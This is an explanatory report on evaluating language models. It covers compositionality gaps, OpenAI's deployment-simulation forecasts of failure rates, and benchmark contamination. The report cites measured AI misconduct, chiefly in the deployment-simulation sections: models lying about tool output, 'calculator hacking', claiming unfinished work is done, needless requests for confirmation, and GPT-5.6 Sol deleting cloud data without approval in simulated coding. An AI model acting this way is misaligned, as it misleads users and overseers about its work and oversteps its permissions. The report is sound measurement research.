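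Li and colleagues did not analyse Claude Opus 5's thinking in this way, so the figure of −0.54 does not describe that model. The exponent ranged from −0.88 to −0.04 in individual cases, and its median for Qwen3.8 27B was −0.15, which leaves 71% of the thinking at k = 10. When the researchers put all GPQA-Diamond tasks, including those that Opus 5 sometimes failed, into random groups of six, the model's total output per task fell by 18%, whereas an exponent of −0.54 would imply a fall of 62%. Opus 5's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, from 89.5% to 88.7%.

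Putting several tasks in one prompt usually helped on two datasets that need little reasoning. Accuracy on StrategyQA, whose questions need a few everyday inferences, rose by an average of 2.4 points with six tasks in a prompt. The researchers suggest that models overthink such questions when each is asked alone.

Within each model, mostly the same tasks lost accuracy regardless of how many tasks were combined, with a correlation of 0.81 after correcting for noise. An evaluator could therefore find a system's fragile tasks by testing them in small groups. The results would not reliably identify the fragile tasks in another system, because the correlation between different models was only 0.24.

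These prompts also combine ten unrelated science questions, which few people would ask at once. The parts of a real request often depend on each other or share information, but Li and colleagues studied only independent tasks from the same dataset. The effect may be wider, since they cite other research in which reasoning also became shorter after irrelevant text or a multi-turn conversation. However, the 7-point loss applies only to random groups of ten test questions.

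### Everyday judgement and arithmetic

AgentCoMa tests problems whose parts depend on each other. Each of its 180 human-written test questions requires one everyday judgement followed by one arithmetic operation. One example from the development set gives the dimensions of a tiled kitchen and a carpeted bedroom that someone is cleaning, and asks how many square metres to mop. The model has to choose the kitchen, because carpets aren't mopped, and then multiply 3.5 by 4 to get its area.

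Alazraki and colleagues tested each question in three forms. One asked only for the judgement (which floors can be mopped), one gave the judgement and asked only for the arithmetic, and one required both. They tested 61 open-weight models with up to 141 billion parameters, much weaker than the best systems of late 2026. The median model scored more than 85% on each step alone and solved both steps separately for nearly 75% of the questions, but it solved only 42% of the combined questions.

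| | Judgement alone | Arithmetic alone | Both steps right separately | Combined question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 83.9% | 68.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.3% | 94.4% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9% | 96.1% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| Average of 16 selected models | 88.1% | 89.9% | 79.8% | 51.1% |
| People | 84.4% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 82.8% |

The average gap for the 16 models is 29 points. Accumulated error cannot explain it, because the fourth column already counts every question on which a model got either step wrong. The gap is roughly 35% by the other definition, which is the share of problems on which a model solved both parts but failed the whole.

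The 45 people in the comparison, who were not experts and worked without calculators or web searches, had no such difficulty. The table therefore shows that the combined questions are not especially hard. It does not show that people do better on combined questions than on the parts, because a different person answered each form of a question. Their "both steps right" figure combines two people's answers, and a single person's figure might be higher.

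The type of combination also mattered. On MultiArith, where both steps are arithmetic, the average gap was below one point. On Bamboogle, where both steps are factual, models solved both steps separately for 53% of the questions and answered 52% of the combined questions correctly. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that training data contain few problems that mix judgement with arithmetic. In one model they examined, the neurons most relevant to the combined questions overlapped by 39% with those for arithmetic and by only 3% with those for judgement. The only other model they examined this way gave a similar result.

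Other differences between the three forms explain part of the gap. The combined question contains numbers that the judgement question leaves out. When the researchers added these irrelevant numbers to the judgement questions, average accuracy across the 16 models fell from 88% to 81%. Distraction could therefore account for about seven of the 29 points.

By asking which floors can be mopped, the judgement question also reveals that there is a choice to make. In the combined question, the model has to notice this itself, which is an extra skill that neither separate question tests. Many real requests require that skill, so the gap still matters to users, but it may arise because the model overlooks the judgement rather than because it can't combine the two steps.

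The limit on response length in AgentCoMa may also have affected some models. Alazraki and colleagues allowed at most 2,048 tokens per response, which may have cut off some answers from a version of Qwen3 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Li and colleagues found that this version used an average of 2,377 tokens on grade-school mathematics problems. The limit could not explain the whole result, because the six selected models without special training in reasoning also had an average gap of 27 points.

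### Failures with every intermediate answer supplied

A model that fails a mathematics problem may have chosen the wrong plan, made a mistake in one step or failed to combine correct results. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a test called OracleLadder to try to distinguish these causes by giving the model increasing amounts of help. A stronger model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, first splits each problem into milestones, which are intermediate results with known answers. The tested model tries each milestone separately eight times. It then tries the full problem eight times without help, eight times with a list of the milestones and eight times with both the milestones and their answers.

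The researchers call a problem a composition gap if the model solves every milestone at least once but fails the full problem in all 24 attempts. This is stricter than the measure in AgentCoMa, where the combined question included no intermediate answers. Across six models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, composition gaps made up 33–48% of the 354 problems. Another language model reviewed these cases and attributed 22–29% of them to grading errors, such as a correct answer in a form that the grading program could not read. Excluding those errors, composition gaps made up 24–37% of the problems.

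These figures do not apply to ordinary mathematics problems, because Wang and colleagues selected the 354 for this kind of failure. They started with 2,000 problems and obtained usable milestones for 1,024. From these, they kept the problems that had at least two milestones and that an anchor model, Qwen3-8B-Base, failed in all eight attempts despite solving every milestone at least once. The share of such problems varies widely by source. In a simpler check, a related model consistently failed 7% of the problems in MATH500, a standard collection, and 63% of those from AIME, a recent competition.

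The test for milestones is also lenient. A model that solves a milestone in only 20% of attempts has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight. With three such milestones, it would pass every test 58% of the time but get all three right in a single solution less than 1% of the time. Accumulated error could therefore explain many failures in the attempts without help, but it cannot explain failures when the model already has the answers to the milestones.

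In those attempts, only the last step remains, from the milestones to the final answer. Wang and colleagues could not test this step alone because its answer is the answer to the whole problem. A model may fail because the step itself is difficult or because the list of milestones omits something it needs. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 failures by one model and found such omissions.

They also labelled 18 of these failures as genuine failures to combine steps. In a retest with every milestone answer supplied, a different model with 8 billion parameters solved 16 of the 18 at least once. Five of the 18 had faulty reference answers. One problem did give clear evidence of a genuine failure to combine steps. Qwen3-8B solved each of the two milestones alone in all eight attempts, but failed the full problem in all eight attempts even when given both milestone answers. With the same help,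 gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts, so the problem was solvable from the information given. Such failures exist, but 24–37% is best treated as an upper limit on how common they are, even within the selected set.

### When the separate tests mislead

*STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) gives a model intermediate answers one at a time to find where it gets stuck. In the paper's example, a problem about income from selling eggs requires an addition, a subtraction and a multiplication. The model fails the problem both on its own and when given the result of the addition, but succeeds when also given the result of the subtraction. The researchers conclude that it can multiply but cannot subtract and multiply within one problem. A model that could not subtract at all would produce the same results, so an evaluator has to test subtraction alone before calling this a failure of combination.

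Testing skills separately can underestimate how well a model will do on a whole task. An and colleagues tested six small models on individual steps from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. On the steps that asked for quantities from a text, the models scored between 11% and 29%. The same models solved 78–94% of the complete problems, which they could hardly have done without finding the quantities. The low scores probably reflect how the separate questions were worded or graded.

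### The effect on a deployed system's accuracy

How much a compositionality gap lowers a system's average accuracy depends on the share of requests that combine skills the suite tests separately. Suppose accuracy on those requests is 29 points lower than the separate results imply, as in AgentCoMa. Average accuracy is then 2.9 points lower than the evaluator expects if such requests make up 10% of use, and 14.5 points lower if they make up half.

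The experiments do not measure this share, because researchers chose the combinations. For a chatbot that mostly answers simple lookups, as Copilot did in early 2024, the share may be small. Coding agents often explain, edit and test in one session, so for them the share may be most of the work. An evaluator needs records of actual use to measure it.

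## The view that systems should be tested on recorded real requests

A company with records of actual use can also test a new model on them. It draws a random sample of recent requests, has the model answer them and counts the failures. The invented suite in section one had no request that combined a lookup with a summary, so the evaluator had no old result to reweight. If 8% of real requests combine the two, a random sample of 100,000 will contain about 8,000 of them, even if the evaluator doesn't know that the combination exists.

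To put this in symbols, let h be a conversation up to a user's latest message, P(h) how often it occurs, and f(h) the probability that the new model's next reply is a failure. The failure rate after release is

r = Σ P(h) f(h).

The designer of a test suite must choose which conversations to include, and an evaluator who reweights old results must sort them into groups. A random sample of recorded conversations requires neither step, because conversations appear in it in proportion to P(h). If P(h) changes, a newer sample will reflect the change.

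The most detailed test of this idea is OpenAI's, published in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call the method deployment simulation. They argue that it reduces the problem of coverage to the problems of replaying enough conversations and recognizing the failures in the replies.

### The steps of a deployment simulation

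1. The researchers randomly sample user messages from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, which they call a prefix, and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking.
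4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list. For each kind, they write instructions for a grader (another language model) and then freeze the instructions.
5. The share of replies that the grader flags becomes the forecast of the new model's failure rate.
6. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates. They also audit the real replies for failures missing from their list.

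The last step makes it possible to check the forecast, but it tests the replay more than the grader. If the grader misses half of all failures, the predicted and measured rates will both be half what they should be, and the forecast will still look accurate. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated earlier, and acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

### Predicting which failures become more common

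The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from four deployments, the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine concern the model's conduct, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished work that it hasn't done.

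The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

They compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them. These hard prompts cover nine of the 20 content categories. In those nine, a category's real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in seven (54%). When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right about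 84% of the changes of at least 1.5-fold.

The difference between 92% and 54% comes from only five cases. Three of these concern extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any of the hard prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, which was counted as wrong. Without extremism, replayed traffic was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. Nine of the 13 cases come from the retrospective forecasts. The result favours replaying real traffic, but a few different outcomes could have narrowed the gap considerably.

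### No clear gain over last period's rates

It takes much less work to forecast that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one did. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the real rate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The table shows three categories in which the simulation did better and three in which it did worse. Rates are per 100,000 replies, and the error is the larger of the predicted and real rates divided by the smaller.

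| Failure | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
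| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. This was 21 times more common than the simulation predicted. If GPT-5.2's conversations supplied about 200,000 prefixes, the simulation found about three cases, while the real rate would have produced about 70, so chance cannot explain the error. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far a developer can rely on the current method.

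For the formal comparison, they scored each forecast p against the K failures found in N real replies:

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

A lower loss is better. Common failures affect the average more because each occurrence adds to K. Without calculator hacking, the total would still have slightly favoured the assumption of no change, mainly because of fabricated facts.

In 8 of the 11 categories where real rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation's estimates were closer to the new rates than the old rates were. This comparison favors the simulation, because the old rates are off by at least 1.5-fold in those categories by definition. In the other nine categories, the simulation's estimates were closer in only three. A developer doesn't know before release which group a category will fall into.

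The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs from three forecasts. This is weaker evidence for the simulation than it seems, because some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the paper's rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when the previous model's rates are used as the prediction.

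Corrections the researchers made after seeing the outcomes also affected the statistics. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. Before the corrections, p was 0.20. A similar test against the hard prompts favoured the simulation in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat it as confirmatory because they had corrected that baseline too.

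Combining the simulation with past rates might work better than using either alone. For harassment, the simulated rate fell 3%, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2 was already in use, and its real rate was 56.0, so the simulation was about a third too low. Applying the 3% fall to that real rate gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, much closer to its actual rate of 63.4 than the simulated 36.5. Across the nine categories for which the paper gives all the necessary figures, the median error is 1.25-fold with this adjustment, compared with 1.49-fold for the simulation alone and 1.38-fold for assuming that the real rate stays the same. Nobody registered this method in advance, and nine categories are too few to establish that it works.

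### An unfaithful replay environment

An obvious objection to replaying old conversations is that people will use the new model differently. Williams and colleagues could measure this effect by also replaying conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4 itself. Write r(A → B) for the failure rate when model A answers prefixes from model B's deployment, and r(A) for model A's real rate. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is r(5.4 → 5.2), and its ratio to the real rate has two factors:

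r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)].

The first bracket holds the model and the conversations fixed, so any difference comes from the replay environment. The second holds the model and the environment fixed, so any difference comes from the older prefixes. These differences can cancel. If the environment halves a failure's rate and the older prefixes double it, the forecast will be exactly right by accident.

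The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Old prefixes therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, and the environment explains at least a factor of eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed.

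This is encouraging for the method, since engineers can improve a replay environment more easily than they can predict what people will ask. It is weaker evidence that drift is harmless. The GPT-5.2 prefixes date from December 11 to January 31 and the GPT-5.4 traffic from March 12 to 26, so the prefixes were only about six to 15 weeks older than the traffic. The two models were also successive versions in the same product. A 2.5-fold error in a failure rate could still take a system past a safety limit.

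### Variation within one deployment

Failure rates also changed while the same model stayed in service. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within each deployment and found that, for the median category, rates varied more within a deployment than between successive models. The change between models was larger only for the categories that changed most. The week a developer samples can therefore matter as much as the choice of model. Users did not cause all of this variation, because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions and other settings during those periods.

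The researchers drew their prefixes from long periods to cover more kinds of use and smooth out seasonal effects. They now think the most recent traffic might have been better. Recent traffic can be misleading too, for example if a developer samples during a school holiday and releases the model when term begins. Thomas and colleagues faced a similar choice between pooling old scores and using the latest one.

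### Agents that use tools

Replay is harder for coding agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one session. The files and services they used have often changed since the original session. An unreleased model with access to live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write what each tool would have returned. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

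A judge, also a language model, saw a real continuation and a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that date, past tool results and read-only access to network services. The rate was somewhat lower with later models, at 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

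OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes one successful forecast. In simulated internal coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took more severe unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI later found an increase of similar size when it monitored real internal use. Some of the simulation's prefixes came from employees' work with an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the simulation already included some use of the new model.

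OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The grader flagged severe actions in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI cautions that employees' coding work differs from outside use, so customers may not see the same drop of about half.

Updating a simulation to keep it realistic can also make old forecasts impossible to check. By July 2026, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the real rates. It checked the new version by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations, and the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure only the error from the simulated environment, because the users and model stayed the same. A fixed suite doesn't have this problem, because its tasks and scoring stay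 the same from one model to the next.

Besides its mix of requests, replayed traffic has the advantage that GPT-5.2 rarely identified it as a test. When asked directly, the model identified at least 98.9% of runs from each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

### Replaying WildChat

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), could replace them despite its unusual mix of users. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. Predictions based on WildChat had a mean error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for those based on recent ChatGPT traffic. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would fail less often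 in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used public chat conversations that were two to three years older than the use it predicted. GPT-5.1's replies to them still showed calculator hacking at close to its real rate, although the models that wrote the original replies had never done it. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new failure if ordinary requests trigger it.

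Sheahan and Carroll report that WildChat was much less useful for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold for all eight misalignment categories, since these six make up most of the eight. WildChat has few long conversations and little tool use, so larger errors in these categories are plausible, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

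Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of them had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. They suggest that both methods may mainly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts. If so, ordinary conversations would be enough to rank the models, but the agreement would provide little information about rare, severe failures.

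Outsiders also usually lack the models' full reasoning, because companies rarely publish it. In the main study, the mean error for misaligned behaviour on WildChat was 2.5-fold with the reasoning and 3.1-fold without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Sample sizes for a failure at 1 in 100,000

Suppose that a model gives dangerous advice in one reply out of 100,000. If the evaluator replays n independent conversations, the chance of seeing at least one case is

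1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n.

The chance of seeing at least one case is 1% for 1,000 conversations, 63% for 100,000 and 95% for 300,000. Seeing one case shows that the failure exists but gives almost no idea of how common it is. The table shows how many conversations an evaluator needs for more demanding purposes, assuming the grader makes no mistakes.

| Purpose | Average number of failures in the sample | Conversations needed |
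|---|---|---|
| See at least one case (95% chance) | 3 | 300,000 |
| Estimate the rate to within about 50% | 15 | 1.5 million |
| See at least ten cases (99.5% chance) | 20 | 2 million |
| Detect a doubling in a new model (80% chance) | 24 in the old model | 2.4 million per model |
| Estimate the rate to within about 20% | 96 | 9.6 million |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) draws on about 200,000 conversations from each of the first three deployments it studied. In a sample of that size, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear twice on average, with a 14% chance of not appearing at all. The paper accordingly puts the method's limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages.

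Finding unknown kinds of failure takes more data than counting known ones. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic would recognize any new kind of failure with at least ten cases. The audit found no new kinds in about 700,000 conversations, which let them rule out any that occurred at a rate above 2.86 per 100,000. A failure that occurs once per 100,000 conversations would appear seven times on average and reach ten cases only 17% of the time, so the audit could easily have missed it.

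Mistakes by the grader matter more as failures get rarer. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 replies and the grader wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000, it will raise about ten false alarms for every real case, and a person will have to check them. The evaluator can replay fewer conversations by oversampling those that seem likely to cause the failure and giving each of them less weight in the estimate. This requires a good guess about where the failure occurs, which random sampling was meant to avoid. Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from the queries most likely to produce the behaviour.

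### Conversations and turns that the replay leaves out

A random sample reflects the proportions only of the traffic it is drawn from. The ChatGPT study excluded conversations with attached files, temporary chats, API requests, ChatGPT Enterprise, and the coding agent Codex. It also excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. These exclusions remove many of the combinations that make real traffic valuable. For example, the sample cannot include a request for both a summary of an uploaded contract and a table of its deadlines.

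How much this matters depends on how often the model fails in the missing traffic. Suppose it fails 10 times per 100,000 replies in the recorded 80% of use and 40 times per 100,000 in the excluded 20%. The overall rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 per 100,000, but a perfect replay of the recorded part would give an estimate of 10, which is too low by a factor of 1.6. Replaying more conversations from the recorded part would not correct the estimate.

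Old prefixes also reflect what people asked the old model. If the new model can edit video and the old one couldn't, the logs contain no video projects. The study replayed one GPT-5-series model's conversations with another model from the series, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence about larger jumps in what a model can do.

Each replay also stops after one reply. All the earlier replies in the conversation came from the old model, so the test cannot show the new model making a mistake in its second reply and relying on it in its fifth. It also cannot show how users react to the new model, or failures that arise from what people and institutions do with its answers. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve estimates of how often single replies fail. But a user may care more about whether an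 hour of joint work ends with a correct result.

Recorded requests also come without correct answers to grade against. A grader can often recognize the 20 categories of misconduct from the reply, the conversation and the model's reasoning, but to measure ordinary accuracy, someone has to work out the right answer to each sampled question. This may take an expert an hour for a legal or medical question, and the evaluator has to repeat the work for each new sample. With a fixed suite, people write the answers once and can reuse them for every later model, as long as the answers stay correct.

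## Why models score lower on later questions

People can reuse a fixed suite for years, and meanwhile its questions or their answers may enter the training data of new models. This is called contamination, and it raises a model's score on the old questions without making it better at new ones. So when a model does worse on questions written after its training data ends, its score on the older ones may have been too high. Drift is another possible cause, because the model may know less about recent subjects. The newer questions may also be harder or written differently.

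Defenders of fixed tests expect later questions to lower every model's score similarly, so that the ranking stays the same. Contamination is a bigger problem for this view than drift, because it raises scores only for models that saw the questions in training. Forecasters expect scores to fall gradually as questions get further from the training data, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff (the date when those data end). Researchers who worry about recombination expect a question's date to matter only if newer questions combine skills in new ways. Evaluators who replay recent requests have less need to know the cause, since a fresh sample already reflects drift and is usually too new for the model to have trained on it.

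### Suites that keep adding questions

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from programming contests on three websites and records the date of each contest. Evaluators test a new model only on problems published after its training cutoff, or after its release if the developer hasn't published a cutoff. The 2024 version had 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024. LiveBench also adds questions over time, and *Test of Time* lists it among the suites that reported lower scores on questions from after models' cutoffs.

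*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) does the same for software repair. Its automated system searches GitHub, a site where developers share code, for reported faults that someone has since fixed. A language model works out how to install each project. The system keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the human fix and every test that failed passes after it. Every model gets the same instructions and five attempts at each task. The public leaderboard flags results on tasks older than the model's release.

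A model's release date is a safer guide than its stated knowledge cutoff for judging which questions it could have seen in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a stated cutoff of January 2025 but came out in February 2026. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) warns that the model may therefore have already seen a physics exam from July 2025, because developers continue training models on high-quality reasoning problems after the first stage.

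A test suite with date-stamped questions also becomes outdated if people stop updating it or keep using an old version. *USA* (September 2026), a paper on training agents, used a LiveCodeBench release whose newest problems date from April 2025. Any model developed since then could have been trained on all 1,055 problems in that release.

### Sudden falls on LiveCodeBench

Several models did much worse on problems published after they were trained. The base version of DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from LeetCode, one of the three websites, and almost none of those from September, the month the model was released. Codestral's score fell from 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped on LeetCode problems published from November 2023, its official training cutoff.

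Two further findings suggest contamination. Scores fell mainly on LeetCode, while those on AtCoder, another of the websites, stayed fairly stable over the same months. A general loss of programming knowledge should have affected both. The scores of GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models also did not change drastically from month to month, so the problems had probably not become much harder. However, LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, so a single month's score is imprecise.

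LiveCodeBench also shows that an older fixed test can rank models wrongly. A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters solved 59.8% of HumanEval+, a popular set of short programming problems, but only 26.3% of LiveCodeBench's easy problems. It beat Gemini Pro on HumanEval+ but did considerably worse than Gemini Pro on the easy LiveCodeBench problems. Jain and colleagues suspect that developers had fitted some open models too closely to HumanEval. The two tests' problems also differ in style and difficulty, so this comparison alone does not prove that suspicion.

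### The same problems in new words

If scores fall on later problems because those problems are harder, the fall should remain when all the problems, old and new, are reworded without changing their solutions. *Test of Time* used a language model to reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the original solutions still worked, then tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on them. The clear fall after the cutoff disappeared, which suggests that the models had benefited from recognizing the original wording of the older problems.

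Rewording questions can remove the benefit of contamination, but it can also make contamination harder to detect. The researchers took 40 scientific papers from the public training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and produced two questions about each, one fill-in-the-blank and one composed by a language model. They estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced OLMo 2's answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the composed ones. OLMo 2 had trained on all 40 papers, so steady scores on composed questions are not evidence that the source material was new to the model.

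In a third experiment, on news events, rewording the questions reduced the drop in GPT-4o-mini's score from 7.6 points to 5.0. Some of the remaining drop probably occurs because the model lacks information about the events, which rewording can't supply.

### A comparison of two models

An evaluator can separate some of these causes by comparing two models trained at different times. In a hypothetical example, one model's training ended before either set of questions appeared, and the other's ended after the first set but before the second.

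| Model | Earlier questions | Later questions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before both periods | 50% | 44% | 6 points |
| Trained between the periods | 65% | 50% | 15 points |

The older model can't have seen either set, so its fall of 6 points estimates the effect of harder questions or drift. The newer model fell by 15 points. The extra

(65 − 50) − (50 − 44) = 9 points

point to familiarity with the earlier period. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

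The calculation assumes that the change in difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. If greater difficulty lowered the newer model's score by 10 points, familiarity would account for only 5. The assumption is least plausible when the two scores are far apart, since the score of a model that already fails nearly every question can't fall much further. Here the scores are close enough that the choice of scale hardly matters. On the probit scale, the older model's score fell by 0.15. The same shift would lower the newer model's score from 65% to about 59%, still 9 points above its actual 50%.

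Chance is a larger problem. With 400 questions in each period, the 95% confidence interval for the 9 points extends about ten points either way if the four scores are independent. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows the interval.

Even an exact figure of 9 points would not show how much came from leaked answers and how much from useful knowledge, because both advantages end at the same cutoff. The newer model's training data may contain the earlier questions with their answers. The data also contain the news, software manuals and discussions of that period, which would help with questions the model had never seen.

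Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate leaked answers from useful knowledge, however many questions the evaluator adds. In the example, leaked answers could account for anything from none to all of the newer model's 65%. The difference matters to a developer because 65% was never a fair estimate of accuracy on new questions if the answers leaked. If the model had useful knowledge instead, 65% may have been right for requests at that time but is now out of date, as the forecasters would expect.

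### Gradual declines and sudden drops

Zhang and Stadie also found a decline that leaked answers could not have caused. They asked five models to predict events that took place at least 30 days after the models' documented cutoffs, and compared the predictions with those of human forecasters. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of the events. When they limited the events to the same few months of 2026 for all five models, no significant decline remained. The models' training data had been more informative about the time just after training than about later months.

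Zhang and Stadie look for a sudden drop in scores at the cutoff date, because a model can have memorized only answers that appeared before then, whereas its useful knowledge should fade gradually. To test this, they trained two copies of a model on the same texts, except that one copy's texts omitted the outcomes of events. The copy trained with the outcomes showed a sudden drop at the artificial cutoff, while the other showed no drop distinguishable from chance.

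On LiveCodeBench, each model was compared with others whose training ended after the newest problem was released. Those later models could have seen every problem, so their scores should change only if the difficulty changes. The table shows how much more each model's score fell at its own training cutoff than the later models' scores did.

| Model | Cutoff | Extra fall (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
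| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 9.0 | Significant |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 9.5 | Significant, but weaker after a check for difficulty |
| GPT-5-Mini | May 2024 | 0.5 | Not significant |
| Kimi K2 | December 2024 | −0.2 | Not significant |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 | Significant in the opposite direction |

GPT-4o's result agrees with the lower scores that Jain and colleagues saw and with the rewording experiment. GPT-5's result shows that the method can fail. Having seen old problems should not make a model worse at them, so the models in the two-model comparison must have responded differently to the change in problems, contrary to the method's assumption.

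In the newest evidence of this kind, Zhang and Stadie found a statistically significant drop in GPT-5.5's forecasting performance at its December 2025 cutoff when they compared its forecasts with those related models had made before the events. However, only 60 questions came from before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models showed a smaller drop that could be due to chance. They found no significant drop for DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6 or GPT-5.4 at those models' cutoffs, but the tests could have missed a modest one.

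Contamination can raise scores substantially when a model sees the same questions repeatedly in training. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed an experiment in which researchers deliberately put benchmark questions and answers into a model's training data. One copy of each question raised accuracy by about 1 point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40 points.

### GSM1k, a new copy of an old mathematics test

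Writing new questions in the style of an old test mostly avoids the problem of changing subjects. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a test from 2021. Like the researchers who rebuilt ImageNet's test set, they wanted to check for inflated scores. They paid people to write new problems without help from language models, and matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to the original. The new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems.

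People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. That is too few people to detect a small difference in difficulty, but the best models of 2024 also did about equally well on both tests, so the new test was probably not much harder.

Some other models, including most versions of Phi and Mistral, did worse on GSM1k, by up to 8 points. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to lose more, with a rank correlation of 0.6. This is good evidence of contamination, though it doesn't mean the models had only memorized answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

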